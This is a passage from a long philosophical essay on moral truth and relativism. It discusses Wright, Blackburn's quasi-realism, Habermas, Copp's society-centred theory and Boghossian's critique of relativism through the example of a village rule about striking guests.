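Wright largely accepts the minimalists' account of the word "true", but thinks that truth is a real property which can consist in different things for different subjects. He argues that the schema itself distinguishes truth from justification. Suppose the villagers have no good grounds for thinking that night fishing is wrong or that it isn't. Then neither claim is justified. But if "Night fishing is wrong" is not true, the schema implies that night fishing is not wrong, and so that "Night fishing is not wrong" is true. The two claims can therefore both be unjustified, but not both untrue. In *Replies Part III*, Wright reports that this argument has had little effect on committed minimalists. They can reply that "true" and "justified" obviously differ in meaning, but that this does not show that truth has a nature to investigate.

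Wright suggests that moral truth might consist in what he calls superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if it is justified in some state of information and stays justified however much that information grows or improves. This account of truth would suit comedy, since it makes little sense to call a joke funny if no human being could ever tell. Many people would say it makes just as little sense to call an act wrong if even the most careful moral thinker could never recognise that it was.

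Much then depends on whose standards of justification count. If each community's own standards count, "Striking an insulting guest is wrong" could be superassertible in the village while its denial was superassertible across the bay. But if careful moral thinking tends towards agreement, a code could be correct even if a community did not yet accept it. Wright calls the extent of this tendency perhaps the greatest unresolved question in moral philosophy.

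Wright proposed four tests for whether truth about some subject is more robust than this. Wright (2022) lists them again in *Deflating inflationism*. The table applies them to moral claims and to one of his examples, the claim that a pond has frozen over.

| Test | Question | The pond is frozen | Striking a guest is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive command | Must any disagreement involve a failing in how somebody formed their opinion? | Yes | Probably not |
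| Width of cosmological role | Do the facts explain anything besides people's opinions about them? | Yes | Only through people's opinions |
| Euthyphro contrast | Do the best opinions track the facts, or help to determine them? | They track them | Disputed |
| Evidence-transcendence | Could the claim be true although nobody could ever find out? | Perhaps, of a pond long ago | Many would say no |

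The ice on a pond explains why people think the pond is frozen, and it also explains why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a man slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Wright can think of nothing similar that a moral fact explains unless someone first recognizes that fact. A realist who identifies wrongness with a natural property such as harmfulness can disagree, since harm has many effects whether or not anyone recognizes it. Wright admits that his argument will not persuade such a realist.

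Wright explains cognitive command by comparison with cameras. If two photographs of a scene conflict, a camera must have been faulty or misused. Similarly, if moral judgements represent facts, every moral disagreement must involve some such fault. Wright doubts that disputes over mercy killing or the status of animals always do. But the test is hard to apply. By the schema, at least one party to any such dispute believes something false, and a critic can count that as a fault in itself, in which case every truth-apt subject would pass. In *Comrades Against Quietism*, Wright (1998) also quotes an objection from Simon Blackburn. To decide whether a moral disagreement shows a cognitive defect, we have to ask whether a lack of sympathy or imagination explains it better, and these are the considerations that lead people to expressivism.

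### Blackburn's quasi-realism

Blackburn calls his project quasi-realism. He starts with attitudes and tries to explain why people are entitled to talk as though there were moral facts. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), he held that expressivists had to earn the right to call moral claims true by showing how attitudes could take the form of statements. He later relied more on minimalism, which lets anyone who makes a moral claim call it true with almost no further argument.

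The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* lists the kinds of sentence that a quasi-realist hopes to justify, including claims that stealing would remain wrong whatever anyone thought of it. In the village, the corresponding claim is "Striking a guest would be wrong even if our whole community approved of it". If "wrong" just meant "what our community disapproves of", that claim would be false, because the community approves in the imagined case.

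Blackburn reads the sentence as a moral judgement. The speaker imagines a village that cheers when a host strikes a guest, and she disapproves of the blow because the guest is still hurt and the host has still betrayed the guest's trust. The cheering is one more fact about the case, and she doesn't think it makes the blow any better. Someone who says the cheering would make the blow acceptable is also taking a moral position, which most people find repellent.

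It is less clear whether quasi-realism makes a code's correctness independent of the community or only entitles people to say that it is. But the view gives people more than a way of talking, because a quasi-realist can sincerely say that the code's correctness is independent. If asked what makes the blow wrong, he will mention the guest's pain, not his own attitudes. He can also reject relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn treats "Neither village is mistaken" as another moral judgement, which anybody with firm views about guests will reject.

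However, the host across the bay can say just as sincerely that striking an insulting guest would be permissible even if everybody disapproved. The quasi-realist explains both claims by the speakers' attitudes. A realist would add that one speaker has noticed something the other has missed.

Blackburn also has to explain how a person can think that her own moral views might be mistaken. He suggests she is thinking that some improvement in her outlook, such as more information or sympathy, would change her mind. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that some of her views may be so stable that no change she would count as an improvement would make her give them up. If so, on Blackburn's account those views can't be mistaken, although she can consistently say that other people's equally stable views are. Blackburn can answer that she never knows which of her views are that stable, so she has reason to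 be modest about all of them. But if we apply Egan's point to whole communities, the villagers can say that the most carefully considered code across the bay is wrong, while their own code could not be wrong once it had been improved as far as possible by their own standards. This falls short of the independence realists have in mind. Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, also concludes that quasi-realists cannot have that independence.

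Ronald Dworkin and Matthew Kramer have argued that supposedly neutral theories about morality are themselves moral positions. If "Morality depends on our attitudes" is a moral claim, perhaps "Moral judgements express attitudes" is one too, and then only people who shared certain moral values would have reason to accept expressivism. Tiefensee takes this threat seriously and thinks that minimalism encourages it, but concludes that expressivists can answer it without giving up minimalism.

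### Creeping minimalism

Once the villager accepts that striking a guest is wrong, she can apply the minimalists' treatment of "true" to other words:

- It is true that striking a guest is wrong.
- It is a fact that striking a guest is wrong.
- Striking a guest has the property of being wrong.
- I believe that striking a guest is wrong.
- My belief represents striking a guest as it really is.

An expressivist can accept all these sentences if none of them commits her to anything beyond her original judgement. But realists used such sentences to state what expressivists denied. In *Meta-Ethics and the Problem of Creeping Minimalism* (2004), Dreier asked what still divides the two sides.

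Dreier's answer, according to Golub in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, was that realists appeal to normative facts and properties to explain what it is to make a normative judgement, whereas expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. Take a villager who thinks that striking a guest is wrong. An expressivist explains her thought by describing her disapproval, meaning what she feels and is disposed to do, and doesn't need to mention wrongness. A realist says that her thought is about wrongness, and so needs wrongness to explain what she is thinking. Both can add that striking a guest really is wrong. Schroeder compares expressivists of this kind to people who believe in God but deny that he directly causes everything that happens. These expressivists accept that there are moral truths, but use them to explain less.

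Dreier seems to be looking in the right place, but his answer needs some repair. An error theorist thinks that nothing is wrong, so he can't use actual wrongness to explain the villager's judgement, yet he isn't an expressivist. He can still say that she represents the blow as having a property, even though no blow has it. So it may be better to divide the two sides by whether they use representation to explain moral judgement. This works only if "represents" means more than it does in the thin sense listed above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier (2018) holds that realists use truth and representation to explain how people think and talk, while anti-realists explain truth and representation by how people use those words.

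The distinction creates a problem for expressivists. If they explain truth by the way people talk, they can't also use truth to explain why people talk that way. Some philosophers, including Huw Price, extend expressivism to all language, so that even "The net is wet" does not represent anything in the stronger sense. Moral claims would then be no worse off than any others, but expressivists would lose the contrast between moral and descriptive claims that they began with.

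David Lewis argued that quasi-realism is a form of fictionalism, the view that people can keep using certain sentences without believing them. In a 2025 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz admits that this suggestion looks bizarre, since Blackburn thinks moral statements express genuine attitudes and not pretence, but he argues that Lewis had not made a silly mistake. Whether Lewis was right depends on the same question about belief. A quasi-realist who condemns the blow believes, in the thin sense, that it is wrong, so she resembles a fictionalist only if there is a stronger sense of "believe" in which she does not.

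### Moral truths that describe no part of the world

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who have called their view cognitivist expressivism, hold that moral judgements are genuine beliefs but do not describe anything. An ordinary belief is a commitment to things *being* a certain way, while a moral belief is a commitment to how things *ought* to be. So "The guest is unharmed" and "The guest ought to be unharmed" have the same descriptive content, but the believer makes a different kind of commitment in each case. In *Morality without Foundations* (1999), Timmons argued that someone engaged in moral thinking can properly call moral claims true. But someone who steps back from all moral commitments, and considers only the meanings of the words and how the world is, will find that these do not settle which moral claims are true.

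On this view, the villager can call the code across the bay mistaken, as she can under quasi-realism, and she doesn't need a detached observer to agree. But Horgan and Timmons still have to explain how commitments about what ought to be can contradict one another, and their answer was the ever-growing list of attitudes that Schroeder criticised.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that some moral claims are true in the strongest sense, not merely a minimal one, but that their truth does not require moral properties to exist as part of reality. He compared them to mathematical claims: mathematicians can prove that there are prime numbers greater than 100 without first finding out whether numbers exist somewhere. On this view, "Striking a guest is wrong" can be true whatever any community thinks, and Mackie's objection that objective values would be queer things to find in the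 universe does not apply. In the third volume (2017), Parfit argued that he and Gibbard had come to agree about a great deal, which suggests that Dreier's problem is more than an artificial puzzle.

T. M. Scanlon defended a related view about reasons in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He thinks that each domain of thought, such as mathematics, physical science or practical reasoning, has its own standards for settling questions, including questions about what exists. Claims that meet their domain's standards need no further support from metaphysics, provided they don't conflict with another domain. Talk of witches fails this condition because it implies false claims about what causes illness or bad harvests, but claims about what people have reason to do have no such implications.

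Parfit and Scanlon both avoid strange moral objects, but their comparison with mathematics is reassuring partly because mathematicians can prove things to each other. Suppose that people across the bay reason carefully by their own standards of honour and conclude that hosts may strike guests who insult the dead. Nothing in their reasoning conflicts with science. Scanlon can fairly reply that whether anyone should act on those standards is a question about reasons, which we have to answer by thinking about reasons. But people across the bay can likewise say that questions about honour have to be answered by thinking about honour. Parfit was more worried by disagreement. He thought that his view would be in trouble if people's moral beliefs would still conflict deeply under ideal conditions, and he tried to show that they would not.

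The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds moral norms to a separate standard, rightness, which he treats as analogous to truth. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he argued that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable consequences, for each person's interests, of everyone following it. To test the village's rule about guests, we have to imagine a discussion that includes hosts, guests and servants from both sides of the bay. Anyone may speak, no one may make threats, and only the strength of the arguments counts.

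In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas explained where the analogy ends. People can agree under the best possible conditions that the net is in the boat and still be wrong, because where the net is doesn't depend on what they say. But if everyone affected would accept a moral norm in an ideal discussion, the norm is right, because there is no independent fact they could have missed. This is close to Wright's superassertibility, but Habermas says more about whose acceptance counts. On his view, a code's correctness depends on what people in general could agree on, not on the community that happens to live by it, since a rule that suits every host may fail once guests have a say.

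Habermas therefore has to explain why an ideal discussion should include everyone and treat them as equals. This looks like a moral requirement, which people across the bay might reject. He answers that anyone who seriously argues for a norm already presupposes this requirement, because arguing means trying to convince others with reasons they could accept. His answer works against a host who strikes his guest and tries to justify it to her, but less well against one who sees no need to justify it to her. It is also natural to think that people in an ideal discussion would accept a rule against striking guests *because* striking them is wrong. If so, their agreement is evidence that the rule is right, but does not make it right.

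## Codes as justified standards: Copp's theory, 1995 to today

Habermas made the rightness of a norm depend on what everyone affected by it could accept, whereas David Copp, a hybrid theorist, makes it depend on what a society needs. Copp agrees with non-cognitivists that rules are neither true nor false, but he agrees with cognitivists that moral claims are true or false.

Copp (1995) defended two theories in *Morality, Normativity, and Society*. According to the standard-based theory, a moral claim is true only if a matching rule has a certain status. The society-centred theory explains what gives a rule that status. Someone can accept the first theory and reject the second.

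### Rules, reports and moral claims

By a standard Copp means a rule that an imperative can express, such as "Do not strike a guest!" In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp argues that it makes no sense to say that someone believes a standard. People subscribe to it, which means, among other things, that they are reluctant to break it and would feel guilty if they did. A standard does not represent the world as being one way or another, so it cannot be accurate or inaccurate. "Striking a guest is wrong" does express something people can believe, and Copp links the two with a schema. Slightly simplified, it says:

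*A normative proposition of kind K is true if and only if a corresponding standard of kind K has the status that matters for K.*

For moral propositions, Copp's 1995 name for this status was "being justified". Applied to the village's rule, the schema gives:

*"Striking a guest is wrong" is true if and only if the standard "Do not strike a guest!" is justified.*

| Sentence | What it expresses | When it is true |
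|---|---|---|
| "Do not strike a guest!" | A standard | Never, and it is never false either |
| "Our code forbids striking a guest" | A norm statement | When the village has the rule |
| "Striking a guest is wrong" | A moral proposition | When the rule is justified, whether or not the village has it |

Etiquette fits the same schema. "It is impolite to wear a hat indoors" is true if the rule about hats has the status that matters for etiquette, which might simply be that it is customary. Copp thinks there may be more to it, since the point of etiquette is to make social life comfortable and pleasant, and following local customs helps with that.

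Copp restricts the schema to simple claims, which ascribe a moral property to something and have no non-moral implications. "Osric was wrong to strike his guest" doesn't qualify because it presupposes that Osric struck her, so a justified rule against striking guests is not enough to make it true. "Striking a guest is wrong or the net is in the boat" doesn't qualify either, because it may be true just because the net is in the boat. Like other cognitivists, Copp has no Frege–Geach problem with longer sentences. He admits that it is harder to say which standards correspond to claims about goodness or virtue.

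The schema does not show that any moral claim is true. An error theorist could accept it, add that no moral standard is justified, and conclude that nothing is morally wrong.

Copp also wants to explain why moral claims seem to tell people what to do. In *Morality in a Natural World* (2007), he holds that they are prescriptive because of their content, unlike a claim such as "I rarely give to famine relief". According to Gampel's review of the book, Copp's explanation is that the property of being wrong itself involves a standard. Someone who calls a blow wrong describes it as ruled out by a justified standard.

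This cannot be the whole explanation, because a norm statement also relates the blow to a standard that forbids it, and a visitor can make such a statement without condemning anything. The difference must lie in the word "justified". Copp's hybrid theory, which he calls realist-expressivism, also helps, because it holds that "wrong" expresses disapproval as well as stating a proposition. But the disapproval plays no part in making the proposition true.

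### What a society needs from its code

The society-centred theory begins with the problem of sociality, as Copp (2012) calls it in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*. People need to live in societies, but familiar causes of conflict make societies worse than they could be at enabling people to live the lives they want. A moral code can reduce this problem if subscribing to it moves people to cooperate. Copp calls the code that would reduce the problem most the ideal code, and he holds that people are morally required to follow it. He describes morality as the solution to a problem in "social engineering".

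On Copp's 1995 account, a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over any other as its shared code. The choice is hypothetical. Which code it would be rational to choose depends on the society's needs and on its non-moral values, if it has any. Its moral values do not count, because otherwise a code's popularity could help to justify it. A society's needs, in Gampel's summary, include physical integrity, social harmony and peaceful relations with neighbours.

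Copp later dropped the reference to rational choice. On his own schema, "A society ought rationally to choose what meets its needs" is true only if a standard of rationality is justified, and that standard would then need its own justification. He had argued in 1995 that this regress was harmless, but the theory is simpler without the regress. A code has currency in a society when people there generally subscribe to it. In the revised version, a standard is justified for a society if it belongs to the code whose currency would best enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values.

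The theory also limits the candidates to codes that people could come to subscribe to, given human psychology. But their existing moral attitudes do not count against a code, because those attitudes may be misguided.

### A community that is mistaken by its own needs

Copp gives the example of a society whose members firmly subscribe to a code that prohibits birth control. Given the society's needs, it might be rational for the society to choose a code that permits birth control. If so, birth control is not wrong there, although everyone thinks it is.

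The rule across the bay, which lets a host strike a guest who insults his dead parents, could be a similar mistake. Suppose the people there need salt to preserve their fish and depend on travelling traders for it. The traders do not know whose parents have died, so they give offence without meaning to. After several beatings they stop coming. The fish rots, and people go hungry that winter. Everyone across the bay still approves of the rule and blames the traders. Suppose also that a strict rule against striking guests would have kept the salt coming and caused no comparable trouble.

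On Copp's theory, "Striking a guest who insults your parents is wrong" is true across the bay, even though everyone there denies it, provided that no other code would do better still. "Our code permits it" is also true, but only as a report of the code they have adopted. A reformer who says that her people have always been wrong about guests can be right, which was hard to explain on Dogramaci's proposal. She can cite the lost salt and the hungry winter as evidence and does not have to appeal to rules her people already accept.

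The code is therefore correct or incorrect regardless of what the community accepts, but its correctness depends on the community's circumstances. Suppose a society across the bay has air so damp that an idle net rots within weeks. A rule that lets people keep idle nets might serve that society best, while a strict rule about returning them serves the village best. Copp compares wrongness to weight, which an object has only relative to a gravitational field. A stone weighs less on Mars than on Earth, and keeping an idle net can similarly be wrong relative to one society and not another.

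Copp's theory is a form of relativism, but Harman's frameworks consist of demands that people accept, whereas Copp allows a demand to apply to a society that has never heard of it. Copp also expects less variation than Harman, because he thinks all societies have the same needs and differ mainly in their circumstances. Some rules might therefore be justified everywhere, though only empirical investigation could show this. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?* (1997), Copp argues that his relativism allows some acts to be wrong without qualification.

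The theory also gives the villager and the host across the bay something to disagree about. If they are both talking about which code would best serve the host's society, at most one of them is right about the blow. Copp used a similar idea against Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who imagined a "Moral Twin Earth" where people use moral words as we do but the words track a different natural property. According to Gampel, Copp suggested that speakers on both planets could intend "right" to pick out whatever is required by the code that would best meet the needs of the society in question. Gampel objects that this seems to make the theory true by definition, which Copp denies. Ordinary speakers also seem unlikely to have anything so specific in mind.

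### Other sources of justification

Copp's schema does not depend on his views about society, because other accounts of what justifies a standard can replace them. Swan (2004) uses the schema in *Copping out on the Anything-Goes Objection* to defend the divine command theory, which holds that a moral standard is justified if God has commanded it. "Striking a guest is wrong" is then true if God has told people not to strike guests. If there is no God, no standard is justified and the claim is false.

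Ideal-code consequentialists hold that the justified code is the one that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. Richard Brandt proposed a related test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives, and he thought they would favour one that did roughly the most for people's happiness. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker held that an act is wrong if the code with the greatest expected value forbids it. He measures that value by the well-being expected if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised the code, with some priority for the worst off. Hooker also counts the burden of teaching the code, so a simple code can be better overall than a complicated one that would otherwise have slightly better results.

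Unlike Copp, Hooker counts the well-being of individuals directly and looks for one code for everybody. The same code can still give different results in different places, for example by letting borrowers keep nets that would otherwise rot. But a rule that helps one society by harming its neighbours would have to pass a test that also counts the neighbours' well-being.

Constructivists hold that moral or normative truths depend on the outcome of a procedure or on what follows from a practical point of view. John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions if they did not know their own place in it. In 1980 he called his approach Kantian constructivism and said there are no moral facts apart from the procedure of constructing the principles. We could likewise ask what rule about guests people would choose if they did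 not know whether they would be hosts or travellers.

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from the individual. She holds that a person who acts for reasons must be able to endorse them on reflection, and argues that anyone who values anything must therefore value his own humanity, and so other people's too. If she is right, even a host who despises his guests is committed to treating them with respect. Sharon Street accepts that reasons depend on a person's own point of view but denies that every point of view leads to morality. She thinks what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from his values and the non-moral facts, so the Caligula in Dogramaci's example might have reason to go on torturing people.

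| Account | "Do not strike a guest!" is justified if | Could a whole community be wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Society-centred theory | It belongs to the code that would best serve the society's needs | Yes, about what serves its needs |
| Divine command | God has commanded it | Yes, about what God commands |
| Hooker's ideal code | It belongs to the code with the best expected results if nearly everyone internalised it | Yes, about the expected results |
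| Rawls's procedure, extended to guests | People ignorant of their own place would choose it | Yes, about what they would choose |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | Anyone who values anything is committed to it | Yes, about what valuing commits them to |
| Street's constructivism | It follows from the values of the person it addresses | Yes, about what follows from their values |

On Street's account, cruel values alone would not make a community mistaken. Copp's 1995 theory also resembled constructivism because it appealed to a hypothetical choice. He now calls that version "constructivist" and prefers his later one.

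### Measuring a society's needs

In the story about salt, the strict rule was plainly better. Suppose instead that the strict rule does more for peace with neighbours, but that hosts who have to swallow insults quarrel more at home. If we could score each rule out of ten on three needs, the scores might be:

| Need | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 7 | 6 |
| Harmony at home | 5 | 9 |
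| Peace with neighbours | 9 | 5 |
| Total, equal weights | 21 | 20 |
| Total, harmony counted twice | 26 | 29 |

The strict rule scores higher if the needs have equal weight, and the lenient one does if harmony counts double. Gampel presumes that Copp intends some quantitative measure, but doubts whether things such as social harmony are really a society's main needs. Even if they are, someone has to set the weights. If people do so by asking which needs matter more morally, the theory relies on the kind of judgement it was supposed to explain.

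A defender can reply that medicine faces the same difficulty. Doctors have no exact scale for comparing a bad knee with poor hearing, yet some patients are clearly healthier than others. Some codes may likewise be clearly worse than others even if no single code is best. Copp recognises that several codes might be equally rational to choose. In that case, a defender could say that only the rules common to all the best codes are justified. There might then be no correct answer to whether a host may strike an insulting guest, but a code that allowed hosts to rob their guests would still be mistaken.

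### Whether a justified code could be vile

In *For Society* (1997), Leist criticised putting society at the centre of ethics. He objected, among other things, that Copp's theory has what Copp, in his reply, calls "nasty" implications. The theory seems to imply that torturing innocent children would be right if a society were in such strange circumstances that the torture served its needs.

Copp answered that the objection runs together two claims, which Swan sets out as follows:

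- If circumstances were different, morality would be such that torturing children was right.
- Morality is such that, if circumstances were different, torturing children would be right.

Copp accepts the first claim, which follows from his account of what justifies a code. He rejects the second, which concerns the content of the code actually justified for us. That code forbids torturing children, and he thinks it makes no exception for strange societies, so we can truly say that torturing children would be wrong there too. In *Morality and Society* (1998), Copp concludes that moral truths could have been different but are most likely "morally necessary".

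Swan makes the same reply in defense of the divine command theory. If God had commanded torture, morality would have been different, but by the morality God actually commanded, torture would still be wrong. He concludes that a moral conviction can conflict with another moral claim but never with a theory of what justifies moral claims.

This goes too far. People who find the implication repugnant may be objecting that neither a society's needs nor a command is the kind of thing that could make torture right. Their objection is evidence that the theory has misidentified what makes acts wrong, and not merely, as Swan says, an expression of disagreement with the theory. And if Swan's reply works for any theory of justification, it gives no reason to prefer Copp's. The members of the strange society could say that torture is right relative to their society as truly as we say that it is wrong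 relative to ours. Copp's best defence is that no real society has such needs.

That defence is weaker when the victims are outsiders. Gampel suggests that most societies may have thrived precisely by teaching that non-members deserve no moral consideration. Suppose the village could raid a weak settlement up the coast every autumn without fear of revenge. Copp lists peace with neighbours among a society's needs, but the raiders may have nothing to fear from these neighbours. In his 1997 paper, he says the theory allows members of other societies, and even animals, to have moral status in their own right, but it does not guarantee them that status. Teaching villagers to rob strangers might also make them trust one another less, in which case the code would not be justified. If it did no such harm, Copp would have to accept that the raids were not wrong relative to the village, and most people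 would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

### Reasons to comply

A host may agree that a strict rule would serve his society best and still not care. Bernard Williams argued that a fact can be a reason for someone to act only if the person could act for that reason. He added that this requires that thinking about the fact could lead the person to act, given his existing motives and accurate non-moral beliefs. If Williams is right, the fact that a blow is wrong gives the indifferent host no reason to hold back.

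Copp rejects the second step. He agrees that it must be possible for a person to refrain from an act because it is wrong. But this requires only that his belief that it is wrong would move him in some possible circumstances, whatever his present motives. The host therefore has a moral reason not to strike, whatever he wants. Copp also denies that moral beliefs always motivate. In one of his examples, Alice believes that God demands capital punishment and that she is obliged to support it, but she is so compassionate that she has no inclination to do so.

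Copp's conclusion is less demanding than it sounds, because he thinks there are several kinds of reason. In *Social Glue and Norms of Sociality*, Copp (2015) explains that each kind corresponds to a general problem that people handle better by subscribing to suitable norms. Morality addresses the problem of living together. What he calls self-grounded rationality addresses the problem of autonomy, which is that temptation leads people away from their own values and needs. Self-grounded rationality requires people to serve those values, meet those needs, and keep their intentions consistent and reasonably stable.

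Moral and self-grounded reasons can conflict. If a host values his family's honour above everything, he may have decisive moral reason not to strike and decisive self-grounded reason to strike. Copp denies that morality automatically overrides other considerations. In *Naturalizm moralny i trzy stopnie normatywności* (2009), a Polish translation of an earlier essay, he distinguishes three grades of normativity. A judgement is normative in the weakest, generic sense if it evaluates or recommends, as judgements of etiquette do. A moral judgement is normative in a stronger sense if it motivates any rational person who makes it, and in the strongest sense if there are reasons to comply with it that a rational person who understood them would not seriously question. Copp thinks morality is normative only in the weakest sense.

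This brings him close to Foot, who compared moral rules to a club's rules about the smoking room. Copp can add that a moral code addresses a problem everyone faces, but an indifferent host can grant this and hope that other people will solve it. Copp replies that the question of whether it is rational to be moral is about how two kinds of norm are related. Morality's authority doesn't depend on the answer, he argues, just as rationality's authority doesn't depend on whether it is moral to be rational. His most recent book, *Ethical naturalism and the problem of normativity* (Copp 2024), argues that views like his can explain normativity better than rivals such as constructivism and expressivism.

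A different difficulty arises when a trader visits from a society whose justified code differs from the village's. His keeping an idle net may then be wrong relative to one society but not the other. To tell him what to do, Copp has to say which society is relevant, or treat both as parts of a larger society with its own code.

### Finding out which code is justified

Hardly anyone forms moral beliefs by comparing the effects of whole codes. Children learn from their parents that cruelty is wrong, long before they could understand a theory about social needs. Copp replies that a belief can be justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer does not know what makes it true. According to Gampel, Copp argues that societies cope better with their problems when their members have true moral beliefs, other things being equal, so the codes of successful societies should tend to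 approach the truth. If so, a villager has some justification for believing what her elders taught her about guests.

Gampel's example of outsiders is a problem here too. If societies have thrived by teaching contempt for strangers, then either success is a poor guide to moral truth or contempt for strangers is correct. Copp could answer that such societies succeeded for other reasons and would have done better with a more humane code. That may be true, but showing it would require a great deal of historical evidence.

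Street raised a more general doubt in 2006. Artiga (2015) sets out Street's argument in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*. Evolution has strongly influenced which moral beliefs people tend to hold. If moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, these beliefs are justified only if evolution led them to track those facts. That seems unlikely, because there is a simpler explanation. A tendency to think one should help one's relatives would have spread because it made people help them, whether or not the thought was true.

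Artiga defends the claim that evolution led moral beliefs to track moral facts. He points out, for instance, that if moral facts are just certain social facts, they add nothing to what everyone already believes in. Copp's own reply, in a 2008 paper, was that evolution did not have to favour moral beliefs *because* they were true, as long as the beliefs it favoured were close enough to the truth for reflection to correct them. This is plausible on the society-centred theory, since beliefs that helped our ancestors cooperate would often match the rules a society needs.

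The reply depends on the society-centred theory being correct, which is part of what a sceptic doubts. This need not make the reply worthless, since we also rely on eyesight to investigate whether eyes are reliable. But people can check eyesight against touch, and it is less clear what could check the theory. The people across the bay could try a strict rule for a few years and see whether the traders came back with salt. They would learn which rule served their needs better, but not whether serving those needs makes a rule correct.

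## Whether a relativist's code consists of propositions or commands, 2002 to today

Copp thinks that a society's needs justify some rules and not others. Most relativists deny that anything ranks codes in this way. They say only that "Striking a guest is wrong" is true in relation to the village's code and may be false in relation to another. In *What is Relativism?* (2006), Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, considered codes made up of moral propositions and codes made up of commands, and argued that neither gives the relativist what she needs.

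Like Harman, he takes relativity in physics as his model, but he draws a different lesson from it. People who want to speak truly about motion should name a frame of reference, and no frame is more correct than another. In morality, this means the villagers should replace "Striking this guest is wrong" with "In relation to our code, striking this guest is wrong".

Harman's formula left moral sentences unchanged but gave them relative truth conditions, so that people unaware of relativity would still be saying something true. Boghossian replies that we could likewise make our ancestors' talk of the soul leaving the body at death true by taking it to be about the loss of consciousness. He thinks that would be absurd, because they meant that a non-physical substance departs. He also thinks that a thesis about what moral sentences mean is not enough for relativism, because a real relativist has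 to rule out absolute moral facts that our language has so far failed to describe.

### A code of false propositions

The most natural reading of "in relation to our code" is that the code entails the verdict. For example, "Striking guests is wrong" entails that striking this guest is wrong. On this reading, the code is a set of general moral propositions, which is how most people think of codes.

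But relativists say that no act is simply wrong, so they have to treat "Striking this guest is wrong", taken as it stands, as untrue. Suppose they call it false. Boghossian's argument then runs as follows:

1. "Striking this guest is wrong" is false, because no act is simply wrong.
2. The village's code consists of more general claims of the same sort, such as "Striking guests is wrong".
3. So the claims in the code are false too.
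4. To accept a code is to believe the claims in it.
5. Nobody can go on believing a claim that she takes to be false.
6. So a villager who became a relativist could not go on accepting her code.

A relativist might reject line 4. Some philosophers of science hold that a physicist can accept a theory, in the sense of reasoning from it, without believing it. Boghossian distrusts this distinction, but he argues that even if it holds, a villager who thinks her own code and the one across the bay are equally false needs a reason to follow hers. She could reasonably say that she prefers a life in which guests are safe, but then she follows the code because of her preference, and what is true relative to the code no longer matters. Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, adds that calling all moral claims false defeats the purpose of relativism, which was to explain how they could be true without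 being absolutely true.

Boghossian also argues that the claims in rival codes cannot all be false. One code might contain "Slavery is prohibited" and another "Slavery is permitted". On the usual view, whatever is not prohibited is permitted. So if "Slavery is prohibited" is false, "Slavery is permitted" is true, and the relativist is committed to a repulsive claim as an absolute moral truth.

This argument is weaker than the one about acceptance. A relativist can reply, as an error theorist would, that slavery is then permitted only in von Wright's weak sense, which does not entitle anyone to own slaves. Boghossian knows that some philosophers reject the usual view, but he thinks it would be strange if relativism were available only to those who reject it. This seems less strange given that anyone who denies that there are any moral facts must be able to do so without asserting one.

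### A code of incomplete propositions

The relativist could instead say that "Striking this guest is wrong" is incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", and is neither true nor false until somebody names a code. But then the general claims in the code are incomplete too. To understand the claim "Striking guests is wrong" in the village's code, we have to complete it by reference to that same code, which requires already understanding the claim. Boghossian concludes that we would never arrive at any conception of right and wrong. He also doubts that anyone can believe an incomplete proposition, or that such a proposition can entail anything.

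The doubt about entailment has reasonable answers. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, quotes one that Harman gave in 1996. Many logicians think that "The present King of France is bald" is neither true nor false, because France has no king. Yet the sentence seems to follow from the premises that either the present King of France or the Queen of England is bald, and that the Queen of England is not.

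Rosen (2007) suggested a more general test in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism: Reflections on Chapter 6*. He was defending relativism about what counts as good evidence, which Boghossian had attacked with parallel arguments in the book *Fear of Knowledge*, but the test works for morality too. We replace the incomplete word with a letter, as in "Striking guests is W; she is a guest; so striking her is W", and ask whether every way of filling in the letter that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Boghossian (2007) granted this for the sake of argument in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism: Replies to Rosen and Neta*, because he thought the problem of acceptance was more serious.

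Martin Kusch tries to stop the regress by denying that ordinary moral claims are fragments. He thinks ordinary people are neither absolutists nor relativists. The villagers learned as children which acts to call wrong, and have never considered whether theirs is the only valid code or one of many. A relativist completes their claims by adding that their code is one of many. The relativist can add this without first working out what the code says, because the villagers already know.

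Kusch's proposal stops the regress but leaves the original question unanswered. If the villagers could understand "Striking guests is wrong" and reason from it before they met a relativist, the sentence already had a meaning. We still need to know whether it expressed a proposition, which would be true or false, or something more like a command.

Relativity in physics doesn't lead to this regress, because a frame of reference doesn't consist of claims about motion. Boghossian says that the concept of moving relative to a frame doesn't contain the old concept of moving, just as the meaning of "alternative" doesn't contain the meaning of "native". But "In relation to our code, striking this guest is wrong" contains the whole old claim, including whatever defect it had.

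### A code of commands

If the code consists of commands such as "Do not strike a guest!", the villagers don't have to believe anything false or incomplete. "Striking this guest is wrong-relative-to-our-code" then means that the commands the speaker accepts forbid striking this guest. There is no regress, because the command does not contain the word "wrong".

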